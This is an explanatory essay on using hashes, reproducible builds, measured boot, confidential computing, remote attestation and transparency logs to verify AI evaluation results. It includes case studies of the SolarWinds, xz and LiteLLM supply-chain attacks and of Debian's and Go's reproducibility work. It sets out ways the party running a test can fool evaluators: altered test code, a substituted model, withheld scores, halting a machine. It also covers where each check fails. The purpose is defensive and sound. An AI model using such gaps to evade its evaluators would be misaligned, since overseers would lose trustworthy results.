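# Reproducible Builds, Transparency Logs and Hardware Attestation for AI Oversight

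## What has to be trusted when an AI system is overseen

AI oversight is the testing, monitoring and record-keeping that people use to judge how an AI system behaves. Software does most of this work, and it runs on somebody's machines. A test result is therefore only as trustworthy as the assurance that the right software ran, unaltered, on the right model. Computer security offers four ways to get this assurance from a distance, all of which predate the current interest in AI: reproducible builds, transparency logs, measured boot with remote attestation, and hardware roots of trust.

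The case for using such tools on AI developers goes back at least to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), which observed that outsiders often struggle to check what a developer says about its own conduct. The paper called for "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can support or undermine, and recommended secure hardware as one way to supply that evidence. It also warned that some important claims cannot be verified.

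Suppose an outside evaluator receives a safety score showing that a company's model refused 97 of 100 requests for help with dangerous acts. The evaluator wrote the test and published its code, but the company did not want to hand over the model, so it ran the test itself on a computer rented from a cloud provider. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the usual trade-off, in which either the evaluator gives up the secrecy of the test prompts or the company risks its intellectual property, and reports a pilot with a Gemini model that set out to avoid it. To act on the company's score, the evaluator has to believe five things.

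1. The test code is the published code. The company may have started from an edited copy, for instance one that counts half a refusal as a refusal.
2. The installed program came from that code. Machines run packages that a build process makes out of source code, and an addition can slip in on the way.
3. This program ran. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, call the property "veracity": without it, an operator can pretend to run what the customer asked for, run something else and send back a false result.
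4. It ran on the named model. The company could have tested a more cautious variant than the one it sells. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, counts lying about the identity of a deployed model among the threats that regulators have to plan for.
5. Nobody changed or withheld the result. A company can also run many tests and send only the best. Trask and colleagues point to the finding of Singh and others in 2025 that one leading lab had tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and then published the top scorer.

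The tools below let evaluators check some of what they would otherwise have to trust the company about. Evaluators who trust the company completely do not need them.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-384, which AMD's server processors use, produces a hash of 384 bits, or 96 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The evaluator can therefore publish the hash of the test code, and anyone with a copy of the code can compute its hash and check that the two match. But a hash doesn't show who published it, so an intruder who can replace the code on a website can usually also replace the hash beside it.

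A digital signature links a file to a named signer. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The checker still has to know whose public key it is. In a certificate, the owner of a better-known key vouches that a public key belongs to a given person, company or chip. Certificates form chains, and every chain ends in a key that the checker has simply decided to accept. Anyone who steals a private key can produce signatures that pass the same check as the owner's.

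Neither a transparency log nor hardware attestation can show that an installed program was built from particular source code, because the source and the program are different files with different hashes. A reproducible build makes this possible to check. Anyone who repeats the build from the same source, tools and instructions gets bit-for-bit the same output, so an evaluator can rebuild the program and compare its hash with that of the installed one.

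### Secure boot and measured boot

Having the right program on the company's disk doesn't guarantee that it ran. A computer starts in stages. A small program in read-only memory loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel loads everything else. Each stage can tamper with the stages after it. For example, a doctored kernel could report the correct hash for a test program that it had altered in memory.

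Under secure boot, each stage checks the next one, usually by its signature, and refuses to start it if the check fails. Under measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next one, called a measurement, records it where later software cannot erase it, and then starts the next stage regardless of the result. The record is usually kept in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that keeps its state separate from the system it reports on. *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), a specification from the industry body Trusted Computing Group, states that a platform may enter any state, including an insecure one, but must report that state accurately. Measured boot is more useful to the evaluator because it produces a measurement that an outsider can judge, whereas the company may itself control which signatures secure boot accepts.

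The TPM keeps measurements in registers. Software cannot write a chosen value into such a register; it can only "extend" it by a fixed rule, in which H is the hash function and the two bars mean that the second value follows directly after the first:

`new register = H(old register || measurement)`

For example, three stages, the bootloader, the kernel and the test program, have measurements m1, m2 and m3, and the register starts at zero. The final value is H(H(H(0 || m1) || m2) || m3), so it depends on every measurement. A toy version of the hash H joins the two-digit register and the two-digit measurement into a four-digit number and keeps the remainder after division by 97. With measurements 41, 27 and 63, the joined numbers are 0041, 4127 and 5363, and the register becomes 41, then 53, then 28.

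| Measurements of the three stages | After bootloader | After kernel | After test program |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected: 41, 27, 63 | 41 | 53 | 28 |
| Altered kernel: 41, 28, 63 | 41 | 54 | 31 |
| Altered bootloader: 42, 27, 63 | 42 | 56 | 37 |

The final value differs in all three rows, even though the test program is the same. Order also matters, since swapping the first two expected measurements changes the final value to 41. In this toy example, an attacker who altered the kernel could choose a test program whose measurement is 60, which would return the register to 28. With a real hash function, nobody knows how to find such a file. The function also works in only one direction, so software cannot remove a measurement once it is in the register, as Arthur and Challener note in *Platform Configuration Registers*.

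An unexpected final value is hard to interpret on its own, so the machine also keeps an ordinary log of the individual measurements. A checker runs the logged values through the rule. If the result matches the value in the register, the log is accurate and the checker can judge each entry separately.

Some component has to take the first measurement, and nothing beneath it can check that it does so correctly. TCG calls this component a root of trust and says it must behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". The evaluator can at most learn from the manufacturer's certificates who made it and how.

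### Protected memory

Measured boot records which software started, but it does not prevent the machine's operator from accessing memory while the test is running. In an ordinary data centre, the hypervisor, which divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, can read and write the memory of all of them. Whoever controls it could copy the prompts or change the number of refusals, for example from 61 to 97, before the score leaves the machine.

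A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that protects code and data even from the operator. A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that holds a whole virtual computer, including its operating system. AMD sells this technology as SEV-SNP and Intel as TDX. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's version works. A small separate processor on the chip generates an encryption key for each virtual machine, and the hypervisor never holds that key. The memory controller encrypts data leaving the chip and decrypts it when it returns. Other hardware checks detect when the hypervisor swaps pages of memory or replays old ones.

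Large models run mostly on graphics processors, so the protection has to extend to them. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Intel's TDX together with Nvidia's confidential mode keeps prompts, outputs and model weights encrypted on the processor, in the graphics processor's memory and on the links between them.

According to Trask and colleagues, the benefit is that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantees. That is true only if the hardware has no exploitable flaw. Asad and colleagues list several limits of AMD's design. It does not rule out side channels, in which an observer infers secrets from timing and similar traces. It does not protect against physical attacks on the chip by whoever houses the machine. It also does not guarantee availability, since the hypervisor can stop the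 virtual machine at any moment. This last gap matters in practice for the evaluator, because even if a TEE keeps an operator from altering a bad score, the operator can still switch off the machine before the score gets out.

### Remote attestation

The evaluator is far from the data centre and needs evidence that can be sent over a network. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement about what software is running, and a distant party checks the statement. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the work among three roles. The attester, here the company's confidential virtual machine, produces the evidence. The verifier compares the evidence with the values that the right software would give. The relying party, here the evaluator, acts on the verifier's finding.

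One organisation can fill two roles, so the evaluator may verify the evidence itself. If it uses a separate verifier, the evidence can take one of two routes. In the "background-check" model, the evaluator receives the evidence and passes it to the verifier. In the "passport" model, the company's machine sends the evidence to the verifier first, then shows the result to the evaluator. The evaluator should care who chose the verifier, particularly in the passport model, where the company's machine contacts the verifier. The verifier relies on an endorser, normally the chip manufacturer, to vouch that the hardware measures and signs correctly, and on someone to supply the expected measurements.

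In outline, an evaluator checking AMD hardware sends a fresh random number to the virtual machine, which passes it to the chip's secure processor. The processor returns an attestation of about one kilobyte, containing the measurement of the software at launch, the firmware versions, some security settings, and 64 bytes that the virtual machine can fill with anything, in this case the random number. The chip signs all of it with its attestation key, which derives from secrets fused into the silicon at manufacture. AMD certifies this key.

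The evaluator then checks that the signature is valid and that the certificates lead up to AMD's root key, of which it already holds a copy. These checks prove only that genuine AMD hardware produced the attestation. The evaluator must also check that the launch measurement matches the expected one, that debugging is off, that the firmware is not older than it accepts, and that the attestation contains the random number. Without that number, the attestation might be a replay of an old one. The virtual machine can also put the hash of its network encryption key into the 64 bytes, which lets the evaluator verify that a score sent over that encrypted connection came from inside the attested machine.

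According to Asad and colleagues, the launch measurement typically covers the virtual machine's firmware, kernel, small initial file system and start-up options, along with the initial state of the processor. It does not cover files that the machine loads later from disk or over the network. The test program is covered only if it is part of the initial image or if a measured stage measures it in turn.

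Model weights are harder to verify because they are large files that usually arrive after start-up, so a valid attestation may not show which model the test ran on. The measured software could hash the weights as it loads them and place that hash in the 64 bytes. The evaluator would then know which file the test used, but without a published reference hash, they would have only the company's word that this file is the product it sells under that name.

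The measurement also doesn't cover changes made after it is taken. Trask and colleagues give the example of a machine that accepts remote logins, where an administrator could log in and change the code after the hardware had signed its hash. The company can prevent this by leaving the login service out of the image, and the evaluator can confirm from the measurement that the service is absent.

### The trusted computing base

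The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. In the set-up Trask and colleagues describe, it includes the firmware, the kernel, the program that starts the other programs, the software that runs packaged applications, and the application itself. A flaw in any of these can undo the guarantee. An evaluator can inspect most of these layers if their source is open. But the lowest layers, the processor's microcode and the secure processor's firmware, are closed, so the evaluator has to rely on AMD or Intel for them.

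Trask and colleagues consider the dependence tolerable, partly because this lowest layer is the same for every customer, so an operator cannot vary it to deceive one evaluator. This argument addresses the risk of a dishonest operator but not the risk of a firmware flaw, which every customer would share. Asad and colleagues say more bluntly that a buyer of this technology exchanges trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one.

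### Which means supports which belief

Withheld results need a different kind of tool, such as a transparency log. This is a public, append-only record in which anyone can detect if an entry has been removed or altered. It helps if the company has to log each run before it learns the score, because a run without a published result then stays visible.

None of these methods shows that the software is good or that the test is valid. Asad and colleagues call a measurement "an identity, not a behavioural assertion", and the hardware can attest a program with a hidden backdoor just as it can a clean one. If the scoring program miscounts refusals, the evaluator receives a wrong number with a valid certificate chain. If the 100 requests are a poor sample of what dangerous users ask for, signing them does not make the sample more representative.

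| Means | Belief it supports | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The test code is the published code | The evaluator got the correct hash from a reliable place |
| Digital signature | The test code is the published code; nobody changed the result after signing | The private key is still secret |
| Reproducible build | The installed program came from the published code | Somebody independent repeats the build |
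| Secure boot | This program ran | The evaluator knows which keys the machine accepts and that the check was on |
| Measured boot | This program ran | The root of trust works, and somebody knows the expected values |
| Trusted execution environment | This program ran unaltered; the operator did not change the result during the run | The chip and its firmware have no exploitable flaw, and nobody attacks the chip physically |
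| Remote attestation | This program ran; it ran on the named model, if measured software also hashes the weights | The attestation key is secret, and a reference hash for the model exists |
| Transparency log | Nobody withheld the result or changed it later | A rule obliges the company to log every run, and outsiders check the log |

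## SolarWinds, xz and LiteLLM as cases of tampered software

A test program usually reaches an evaluator as a finished package. Its developers keep the source code in a repository, which records every change. In some projects, a maintainer packs each new version into a release archive, a single file that others download and build from. A build machine turns the source into a program, and someone with the right credentials uploads it to the site that users install from. An attacker can tamper with the software at any of these points, and a check that catches tampering at one point may miss it at another. The SolarWinds attack compromised the build machine, the xz attack used a trusted maintainer and the release archive, and the LiteLLM attack used stolen upload credentials.

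### SolarWinds: the build machine

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose program Orion helps organisations monitor their computer networks. According to the company's January 2021 timeline, intruders had access to its systems by September 2019. They spent that autumn testing whether they could insert harmless code into Orion, and in February 2020 they added a backdoor. Customers could download the first affected update from 26 March. In June the intruders removed their tool from the build machines, but customers kept running the infected versions.

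CrowdStrike, a security firm that investigated the break-in, found that a program on the build machine had swapped one source file for a doctored copy during the build and then put the original back. The intruders therefore did not need to change the source code repository. SolarWinds signed the finished update with its genuine key, as it signed every update, so a customer who checked the signature would have confirmed that the update came from SolarWinds but would not have detected the tampering.

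The infected updates went unnoticed for more than eight months, until the security company FireEye, one of the victims, investigated its own break-in. FireEye discovered in late 2020 that somebody had stolen its hacking tools. An early clue was a second phone that someone had registered to receive an employee's login codes. FireEye traced the intrusion to Orion and published its findings on 13 December 2020.

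SolarWinds told US regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The attackers used the backdoor against far fewer of them; the White House's count in February 2021 was nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

### xz Utils: the maintainer and the release archive

xz Utils is a free data-compression tool that most Linux systems include. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, looked after it. In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending improvements. During 2022 several other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed for a second maintainer. Jia Tan gained the right to change the repository, and by March 2023 was publishing releases.

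Jia Tan released two versions of xz that contained a backdoor, 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024 and 5.6.1 on 9 March. On an affected system, the backdoor let the holder of a particular secret key run commands through the remote-login service. Most of the backdoor sat in the public repository, disguised as test data, where it did nothing by itself. The build script that activated it was only in the release archive.

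An extra file in the archive did not look suspicious. Projects like xz routinely add some generated build scripts to their release archives so that users do not have to install the tools that generate them. The archive therefore differs from the repository in every version, and few people compare the two.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor by accident. Logins on a test system running Debian, a widely used version of Linux, took about half a second longer than before and used a surprising amount of processor time. Freund traced the delay to xz and published the discovery on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first infected release. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test and frequently updated versions of Linux, including Debian's testing branch and pre-release versions of Fedora. The stable versions that most servers run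 had not yet adopted it, but they might have if Freund had ignored the delay.

### Trivy and LiteLLM: the publishing credentials

LiteLLM is open-source software that lets developers call models from many AI companies through one interface. It comes as a Python library and as a gateway, a server that logs requests and passes them on to the models. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) puts LiteLLM's downloads at roughly three million a day.

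The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a security tool from the company Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run Trivy automatically in the same system that builds and publishes their releases. Robert (2026), a commentator on the case, dates the first break-in to late February 2026, when an attacker exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's own automation and stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced some, but not all, of its credentials.

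On 19 March an attacker used compromised credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. According to the project's advisory, reproduced in Docker's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), it was available for about three hours. The attacker also moved 76 of the 77 version tags of the component that runs Trivy on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code. A tag is a label that points to one version of the code, and anyone with sufficient access can point it to another. For about twelve hours, a project set to use an old, trusted version of the component could receive malicious code instead.

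Two more malicious versions, 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, appeared on the download site Docker Hub on 22 March and stayed there for about ten hours. A post on Openwall's security mailing list (2026) notes that neither had a corresponding release or tag on GitHub. Aqua Security concluded that the attacker had regained access after the company first tried to contain the breach. It saw no sign that the Trivy versions in its commercial products were affected.

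LiteLLM ran Trivy as part of its own security checks. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, gives the company's account of what went wrong. LiteLLM had not fixed which version of Trivy to use, so its system could pick up a malicious one. Every step of the pipeline ran in one shared environment, which also held the credentials for publishing releases as fixed values. The company believes that the compromised scanner could read these credentials and that the attackers took them. One set was for PyPI, the Python Package Index, from which Python users install most of their software.

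The stolen credentials still worked on 24 March, about 33 hours after the last malicious Trivy version was removed. At 10:39 UTC that day, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 on PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed thirteen minutes later (asadani, 2026, *The LiteLLM PyPI Attack*), and neither version had a matching tag or release on GitHub. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attacker appears to have bypassed the official pipeline and uploaded the packages directly. Both versions searched the user's machine for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to a server outside LiteLLM's control. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces malicious releases of another package, telnyx, to the same exposure through Trivy.

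#### Discovery and the hours of availability

Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, installed LiteLLM on a computer that soon ran out of memory and froze, which led McMahon to the malware. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes the freeze as an unintended side effect of the malicious code. Without this fault, the malware might have gone on stealing credentials for much longer.

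FutureSearch reported the package to PyPI and posted updates during the day in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). At 13:03 UTC, it noted that the owner's account had closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned" and that hundreds of bots were flooding the discussion. FutureSearch inferred that the attackers very probably controlled the LiteLLM author's accounts. Users who went to the project's own page for news were therefore reading a discussion that the attackers could interfere with.

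Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, which would be around 11:20 UTC. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert to British health organisations, puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00. Despite its 40-minute figure, LiteLLM warns anyone who installed or upgraded LiteLLM from PyPI between 10:39 and 16:00 that they may be affected.

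#### Who was exposed

People who installed LiteLLM that day without specifying a version were most at risk. Some got it only because another program they installed depended on it. The company's examples of such programs include AI agent frameworks and orchestration tools but no evaluation or monitoring tools. However, its own gateway logs model requests, and the gateway contained malicious code in both versions. People who used the company's cloud service or its official Docker image (a ready-made package of the gateway), or who installed LiteLLM from its GitHub repository, were safe.

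InfoQ reports more than 40,000 downloads of a compromised version of LiteLLM. Qualysec's *Trivy Breach Cascades Into LiteLLM, Potentially Exposing Thousands of Organizations* (2026) cites PyPI for a figure of over 119,000. Automated systems may download the same package many times, so neither figure is a count of victims. The AI recruiting firm Mercor came forward early. SecurityWeek (2026) reported on 2 April that Mercor was investigating a breach tied to LiteLLM, while the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken four terabytes of the company's data.

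In August, the security company CloudSEK (2026) announced much larger numbers. It said it had identified more than 2,500 organisations that "may have been potentially affected", along with 434,000 software pipelines. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) reports that CloudSEK built its dataset from roughly 434,000 files that the attackers had captured, and that the totals are not a count of victims. Qualysec also warns against counting each file as a separate pipeline.

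Most of the organisations were probably not victims of LiteLLM. SOCRadar, another security company, identified 2,188 organisations in the attackers' records. Codekeeper's *Trivy Compromise, Not LiteLLM, Drove Most of the March Supply Chain Exposure* reports that the attackers had collected data from 95% of them before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared on 24 March. That leaves about 110 organisations whose exposure could have begun with LiteLLM. SecurityWeek first attributed all 2,500 to LiteLLM, but two days later it published a second article pointing to Trivy instead. The dates make SOCRadar's reading more convincing and suggest that the Trivy compromise did more damage than the LiteLLM one.

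### The second LiteLLM compromise

After March, LiteLLM separated the steps of its pipeline and began signing its Docker images so that users could check that a release came from the company. Dholakia and Jaff said they wanted releases to be safe even if someone stole the publishing credentials again. On 21 October 2026, an attacker got a malicious version, 1.107.0, through the new system. LiteLLM (2026) wrote that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" it.

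*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when a file containing a master key went into a public repository by mistake. The key gave access to an experimental internal platform for running AI agents. The company removed the file and noted that it had to revoke the key, but never did. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The company had given the platform this token so that agents could propose code changes, but had not restricted the token to that use.

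The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens and changed the release system to take its source code from a malicious repository. Publishing a release normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That same week, the company had relaxed this rule to allow more frequent releases, so any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and the other to approve it. Wang adds that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

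The release appeared at around 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM noticed it shortly before 13:00, froze the PyPI release by 13:23 and removed the Docker images by 14:20. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Wiz of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

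### How the defences would have fared

Rebuilding the software independently, comparing the release with the repository, and keeping a public record of releases would each have caught some of these attacks. The results below apply only if someone carried out the check.

| Case and point of entry | Independent rebuild | Comparison of release with repository | Public record of releases |
|---|---|---|---|
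| SolarWinds, 2020: build machine | Mismatch, if the build is reproducible and the second machine is clean | Not possible directly, because customers received compiled programs | An ordinary entry |
| xz Utils, 2024: maintainer and release archive | Match if built from the archive; mismatch if built from the repository | Shows the added build script, among many harmless differences | An ordinary entry |
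| LiteLLM, March 2026: publishing credentials | No tagged source to build from; mismatch with the existing code | Shows the malicious code | Two releases with no matching tag |
| LiteLLM, October 2026: release pipeline | Mismatch if built from the official repository | Shows the malicious code | An ordinary entry, unless the record also names the source repository |

#### Rebuilding

Of the three cases, SolarWinds is the one that rebuilding suits best. The attackers compromised the build machine but left the source in the repository clean, so a second machine working from the same source would have produced a version of Orion without the backdoor, and the two hashes would have differed. Only SolarWinds could have run this check, because Orion's source is not public. The company later adopted a process that builds each release along several separate paths and compares the results. This works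 only if the builds are reproducible. If every build differs slightly anyway, for instance because the program contains the time it was built, a mismatch is not evidence of tampering. The second machine also needs a trustworthy compiler, since a compromised one could insert the same backdoor in both builds.

The same check would have passed the infected version of xz. Debian built its xz package from the release archive that Jia Tan had made. A volunteer verifying the package in March 2024 would have unpacked the same archive, installed the same compiler and tools, and followed the same instructions. The build script in the archive would have added the backdoor on the volunteer's machine, just as it did on Debian's. Both machines would have produced the same backdoored program, bit for bit, so the hashes would have matched.

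The match is genuine because the program did come from this archive, but Jia Tan had tampered with the archive when making it. If the volunteer had started from the public repository, the activating script would have been missing, the disguised test data would have stayed inert, and the result would have differed from Debian's package. A rebuild is therefore informative only if the checker and the people who might be attacked agree on which source to build from. For an evaluator's test program, that source should be the repository that people review.

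A rebuilder could not have started on the March releases of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, because no source was tagged with either version number. The missing tags alone should have been a reason not to install them. In October, a rebuild from the official repository would have exposed the tampering, because the pipeline had taken its source from somewhere else. But a rebuilder who trusted the pipeline's altered settings would have reproduced the attacker's build.

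#### Comparing the release with the repository

This comparison is easiest for a project like LiteLLM, because a Python package consists largely of readable source files. After the March attack, LiteLLM checked its earlier releases this way. It hashed each published file, searched for traces of the malware and compared the contents with the corresponding code on GitHub. It lists 20 PyPI releases and 20 Docker images as clean, and Dholakia and Jaff say that the company Veria Labs independently reviewed the last 20 versions. The same comparison on the morning of 24 March would have revealed the tampering.

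Comparing the xz release with its repository would have taken more work. The checker would have had to generate a fresh archive from the repository with the same tools, compare it with the released archive, discard the expected differences and examine the rest. That would have exposed the activating script but not the disguised test data, which was in both the repository and the release. Jia Tan also had permission to put the script in the repository, and probably kept it out to avoid attention. If the script had been there, the archive and a rebuilt program would both have matched the repository, and only someone who read the code closely could have found the backdoor.

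#### Recording releases in public

A public record helps most when an attacker publishes something that the rightful owner did not. Version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM is one example, as are the two Trivy images that appeared on Docker Hub without matching releases on GitHub. But PyPI and Docker Hub are already public, so anyone could see those releases. A record would have stopped them only if somebody had been watching for unexpected entries, or if installation software had rejected any package without a logged statement of the code and pipeline that produced it. After the March attack, LiteLLM planned to publish such statements.

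SolarWinds and Jia Tan were the authorised publishers of the software they released. A transparency log would have recorded their infected versions as normal, and every customer could have confirmed that they had the same infected file as everyone else. After the discovery, the log would have helped identify which versions to remove. It would also have shown whether the attackers had sent a special version to selected victims, though neither attack required one.

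The October release of LiteLLM also shows the limits of signatures. The company's pipeline had signed it, so the attacker's version would have passed a signature check just as a real one would. LiteLLM replaced its signing key two days later, and in November it moved to a method that does not rely on a stored key. This makes the key harder to steal, but the October attacker only needed to get the pipeline to use it.

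#### Time to check

All of these checks take time, and LiteLLM users had little. An automated system that installs each new version within minutes will usually install it before anyone can compare the files. After March, LiteLLM proposed a waiting period before its own pipeline adopts new versions of other packages. A one-day wait would have kept out Trivy 0.69.4 and all three malicious versions of LiteLLM, because their publishers withdrew each of them within hours. It would not have helped projects that used the moved Trivy tags, because moving the tags changed the contents of old versions. Those projects needed to request the code by its hash, which an attacker cannot redirect to different code.

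Waiting also depends on somebody else installing the release first. McMahon found the March malware because it froze a computer on which it had just been installed, and if everyone had waited a day, the discovery might have come a day later. A short delay offers little protection against a quieter attack. The xz backdoor went unnoticed for 34 days, and the one in Orion for more than eight months.

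## Debian and Go as cases of rebuilding software to check it

A second build could have exposed the tampering at SolarWinds only if two untampered builds of Orion gave identical files, and most software does not build identically by default. When Debian's volunteers first rebuilt their packages in bulk, in September 2013, 24% came out the same. The other 76% differed because their build tools had recorded details such as the time of day, and nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with them.

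### Why two builds differ

In *Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains* (2023), Russ Cox, an engineer on the programming language Go, uses the term "relevant input" for anything that can change the output of a build. The source code should be a relevant input, but many tools write the time into the files they make, so the clock becomes one too when it should not be.

| Cause | How it gets into the package | Usual remedy |
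|---|---|---|
| Current time | Archives and manuals record when somebody made them | Use a fixed time taken from the source |
| File order | The operating system lists a folder's files in varying order, and the archive keeps that order | Sort the files first |
| Folder path | Debugging information names the folder that held the source | Cut the path or replace it with a standard one |
| User account | Archives record the number of the user who made them | Clear the number |
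| Locale | Language settings change text encoding and sorting | Build with one fixed setting |
| Parallel work | Tasks that run side by side finish in varying order | Sort the results before writing them |
| Compiler and libraries | Different versions translate the same code differently | Record the versions and install the same ones |

Timestamps are the usual reason a rebuilt package differs from the original. Holger Levsen, who runs Debian's rebuilding service, showed a slide of common causes in his talk *reproduce.debian.net* (2026) that lists "timestamps" six times before build paths.

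The toy hash from the measured-boot example, the remainder after division by 97, shows how one timestamp makes the comparison fail. Suppose a package consists of the minute it was packed, followed by a program made of two numbers, 52 and 18. The developer packs it at 31 minutes past the hour, and a rebuilder packs it at 47 minutes past.

| Build | Minute | Program | Hash of the package |
|---|---|---|---|
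| Developer's | 31 | 52, 18 | 65 |
| Rebuilder's | 47 | 52, 18 | 15 |
| Either one, with the minute copied from the source | 14 | 52, 18 | 9 |
| Altered program, with the minute copied from the source | 14 | 53, 18 | 12 |

The developer and the rebuilder have the same program, but their hashes are 65 and 15. Once both copy the minute from the source, they both get 9, and a different hash, such as 12, is a reason to investigate. Go also takes the time from its source. A file in the source of Go 1.21.0 gives the time as 20:14:06 on 4 August 2023, and the packaging program writes that time into the archives whenever it runs.

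Some inputs are much harder to spot. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates this work across many kinds of software, described two in its May report. One package contained the version number of the kernel on the build machine. In the other case, one rebuilder of Arch Linux reproduced the search tool grep and another could not, because the build fetched translations from a remote site that had changed in the meantime. Developers use diffoscope to find such causes. It unpacks two files layer by layer and shows where they differ.

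### Go

The Go toolchain is the set of programs, including the compiler, that turns Go code into something a computer can run. According to Cox, its developers had worked towards reproducible builds since version 1.10 and achieved them in version 1.21, in August 2023.

Go's developers began with randomness inside the compiler. Go deliberately varies the order in which it goes through certain tables, and parallel tasks add more variation, so the developers had to find each list whose order could vary and sort it. But a sorting routine may put either of two equally ranked items first, and different versions of Go ordered such items differently. This mattered because the compiler is written in Go, so every build needs an older version of Go to start from. The developers solved the problem by giving the older version a copy of the new sorting code.

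The next input was the C compiler on the build machine, which Go had used for its networking code. Version 1.20 stopped shipping that code precompiled, and version 1.21 removed the C compiler from the toolchain's build. Version 1.21 also removed directory paths and user IDs, fixed a stray backslash that appeared only on Windows, and changed a rule that had given different results on different ARM processors. The source code is now the only relevant input. Google builds each release on a Linux machine and a Windows machine and goes ahead with it only if the archives match bit for bit.

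Signatures are an exception, because Apple's computers won't run the toolchain without a signature from an approved key, and Google can't give that key to outsiders. So the checking program strips the signatures and compares the rest. For the macOS and Windows installers, it compares the files inside.

Google runs this program every night. The run of 19 January 2026 took just over two hours and reproduced the second release candidate of version 1.26, according to the log that Go (2026) publishes. Anyone worried about Google itself needs an independent check. *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025) describes one run by Andrew Ayer, who had earlier written some of Debian's reproducibility tools. Ayer's service rebuilds each new toolchain and compares its hash with the one in the Go checksum database, a public log. By 29 October 2025, it had reproduced all 2,672 toolchains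 since version 1.21.0.

Ayer's rebuild of Go 1.21.0 for 32-bit ARM processors matched Google's only after Ayer used the same wrong setting that Google had used by accident. Ayer also relied on Google's code to strip the Apple signatures and at first could not rule out that it might strip a backdoor too. After studying the file format, Ayer became confident that it does not. A larger gap is that Ayer downloads the source code from Google, which could in principle send only Ayer a copy containing the same backdoor as the published program. Ayer publishes the hash of every source archive so that others can compare it with the hash of their own copy.

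### Debian

Go's developers control one toolchain, while Debian distributes tens of thousands of packages that other people wrote. Debian mostly records the build inputs instead of removing them. Each official build comes with a file listing the exact versions of the compiler and other tools, and a rebuilder installs the same ones.

Two tests measure the results. The older one builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions. Reproducible Builds counts 36,485 packages (95.4%) that came out identical and 1,256 (3.3%) that did not in forky, Debian's next stable version, on ordinary PC and server processors. Most of the remainder failed to build. The newer test tries to recreate the files that Debian ships. In a follow-up on the new policy (2026), Paul Gevers of Debian's release team called this the test that matters to users. Only this test can reveal a compromised build machine,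 because the older one doesn't check the files such a machine produced.

On the newer test, the share was under 30% in November 2024, according to the announcement of a talk by Levsen (2024), *Reproducible Builds*. By May 2026, Levsen reported 97.2% for forky on the same processors and 95.6% for trixie, the current stable version. The share was lower for trixie's security updates, at 82.7%, although only 15 source packages accounted for the failures.

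A high percentage of reproducible packages can mislead, because an attacker needs only one unreproducible package, and it can be an important one. Levsen's slides show a machine on which 97.35% of installed packages were reproducible, but 60 of the 2,268 were not. In *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released* (2025), kpcyrd, the developer who wrote the rebuilding software, gave the Linux kernel as an example of an unreproducible package.

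#### From "should" to "must"

Debian added a rule in August 2017 that packages "should" build reproducibly (Reproducible Builds, 2017). In May 2026, Gevers announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages" (Gevers, 2026). Debian's software now blocks new packages from the testing branch, which becomes the next stable version, if rebuilders cannot reproduce them. It also blocks existing packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are.

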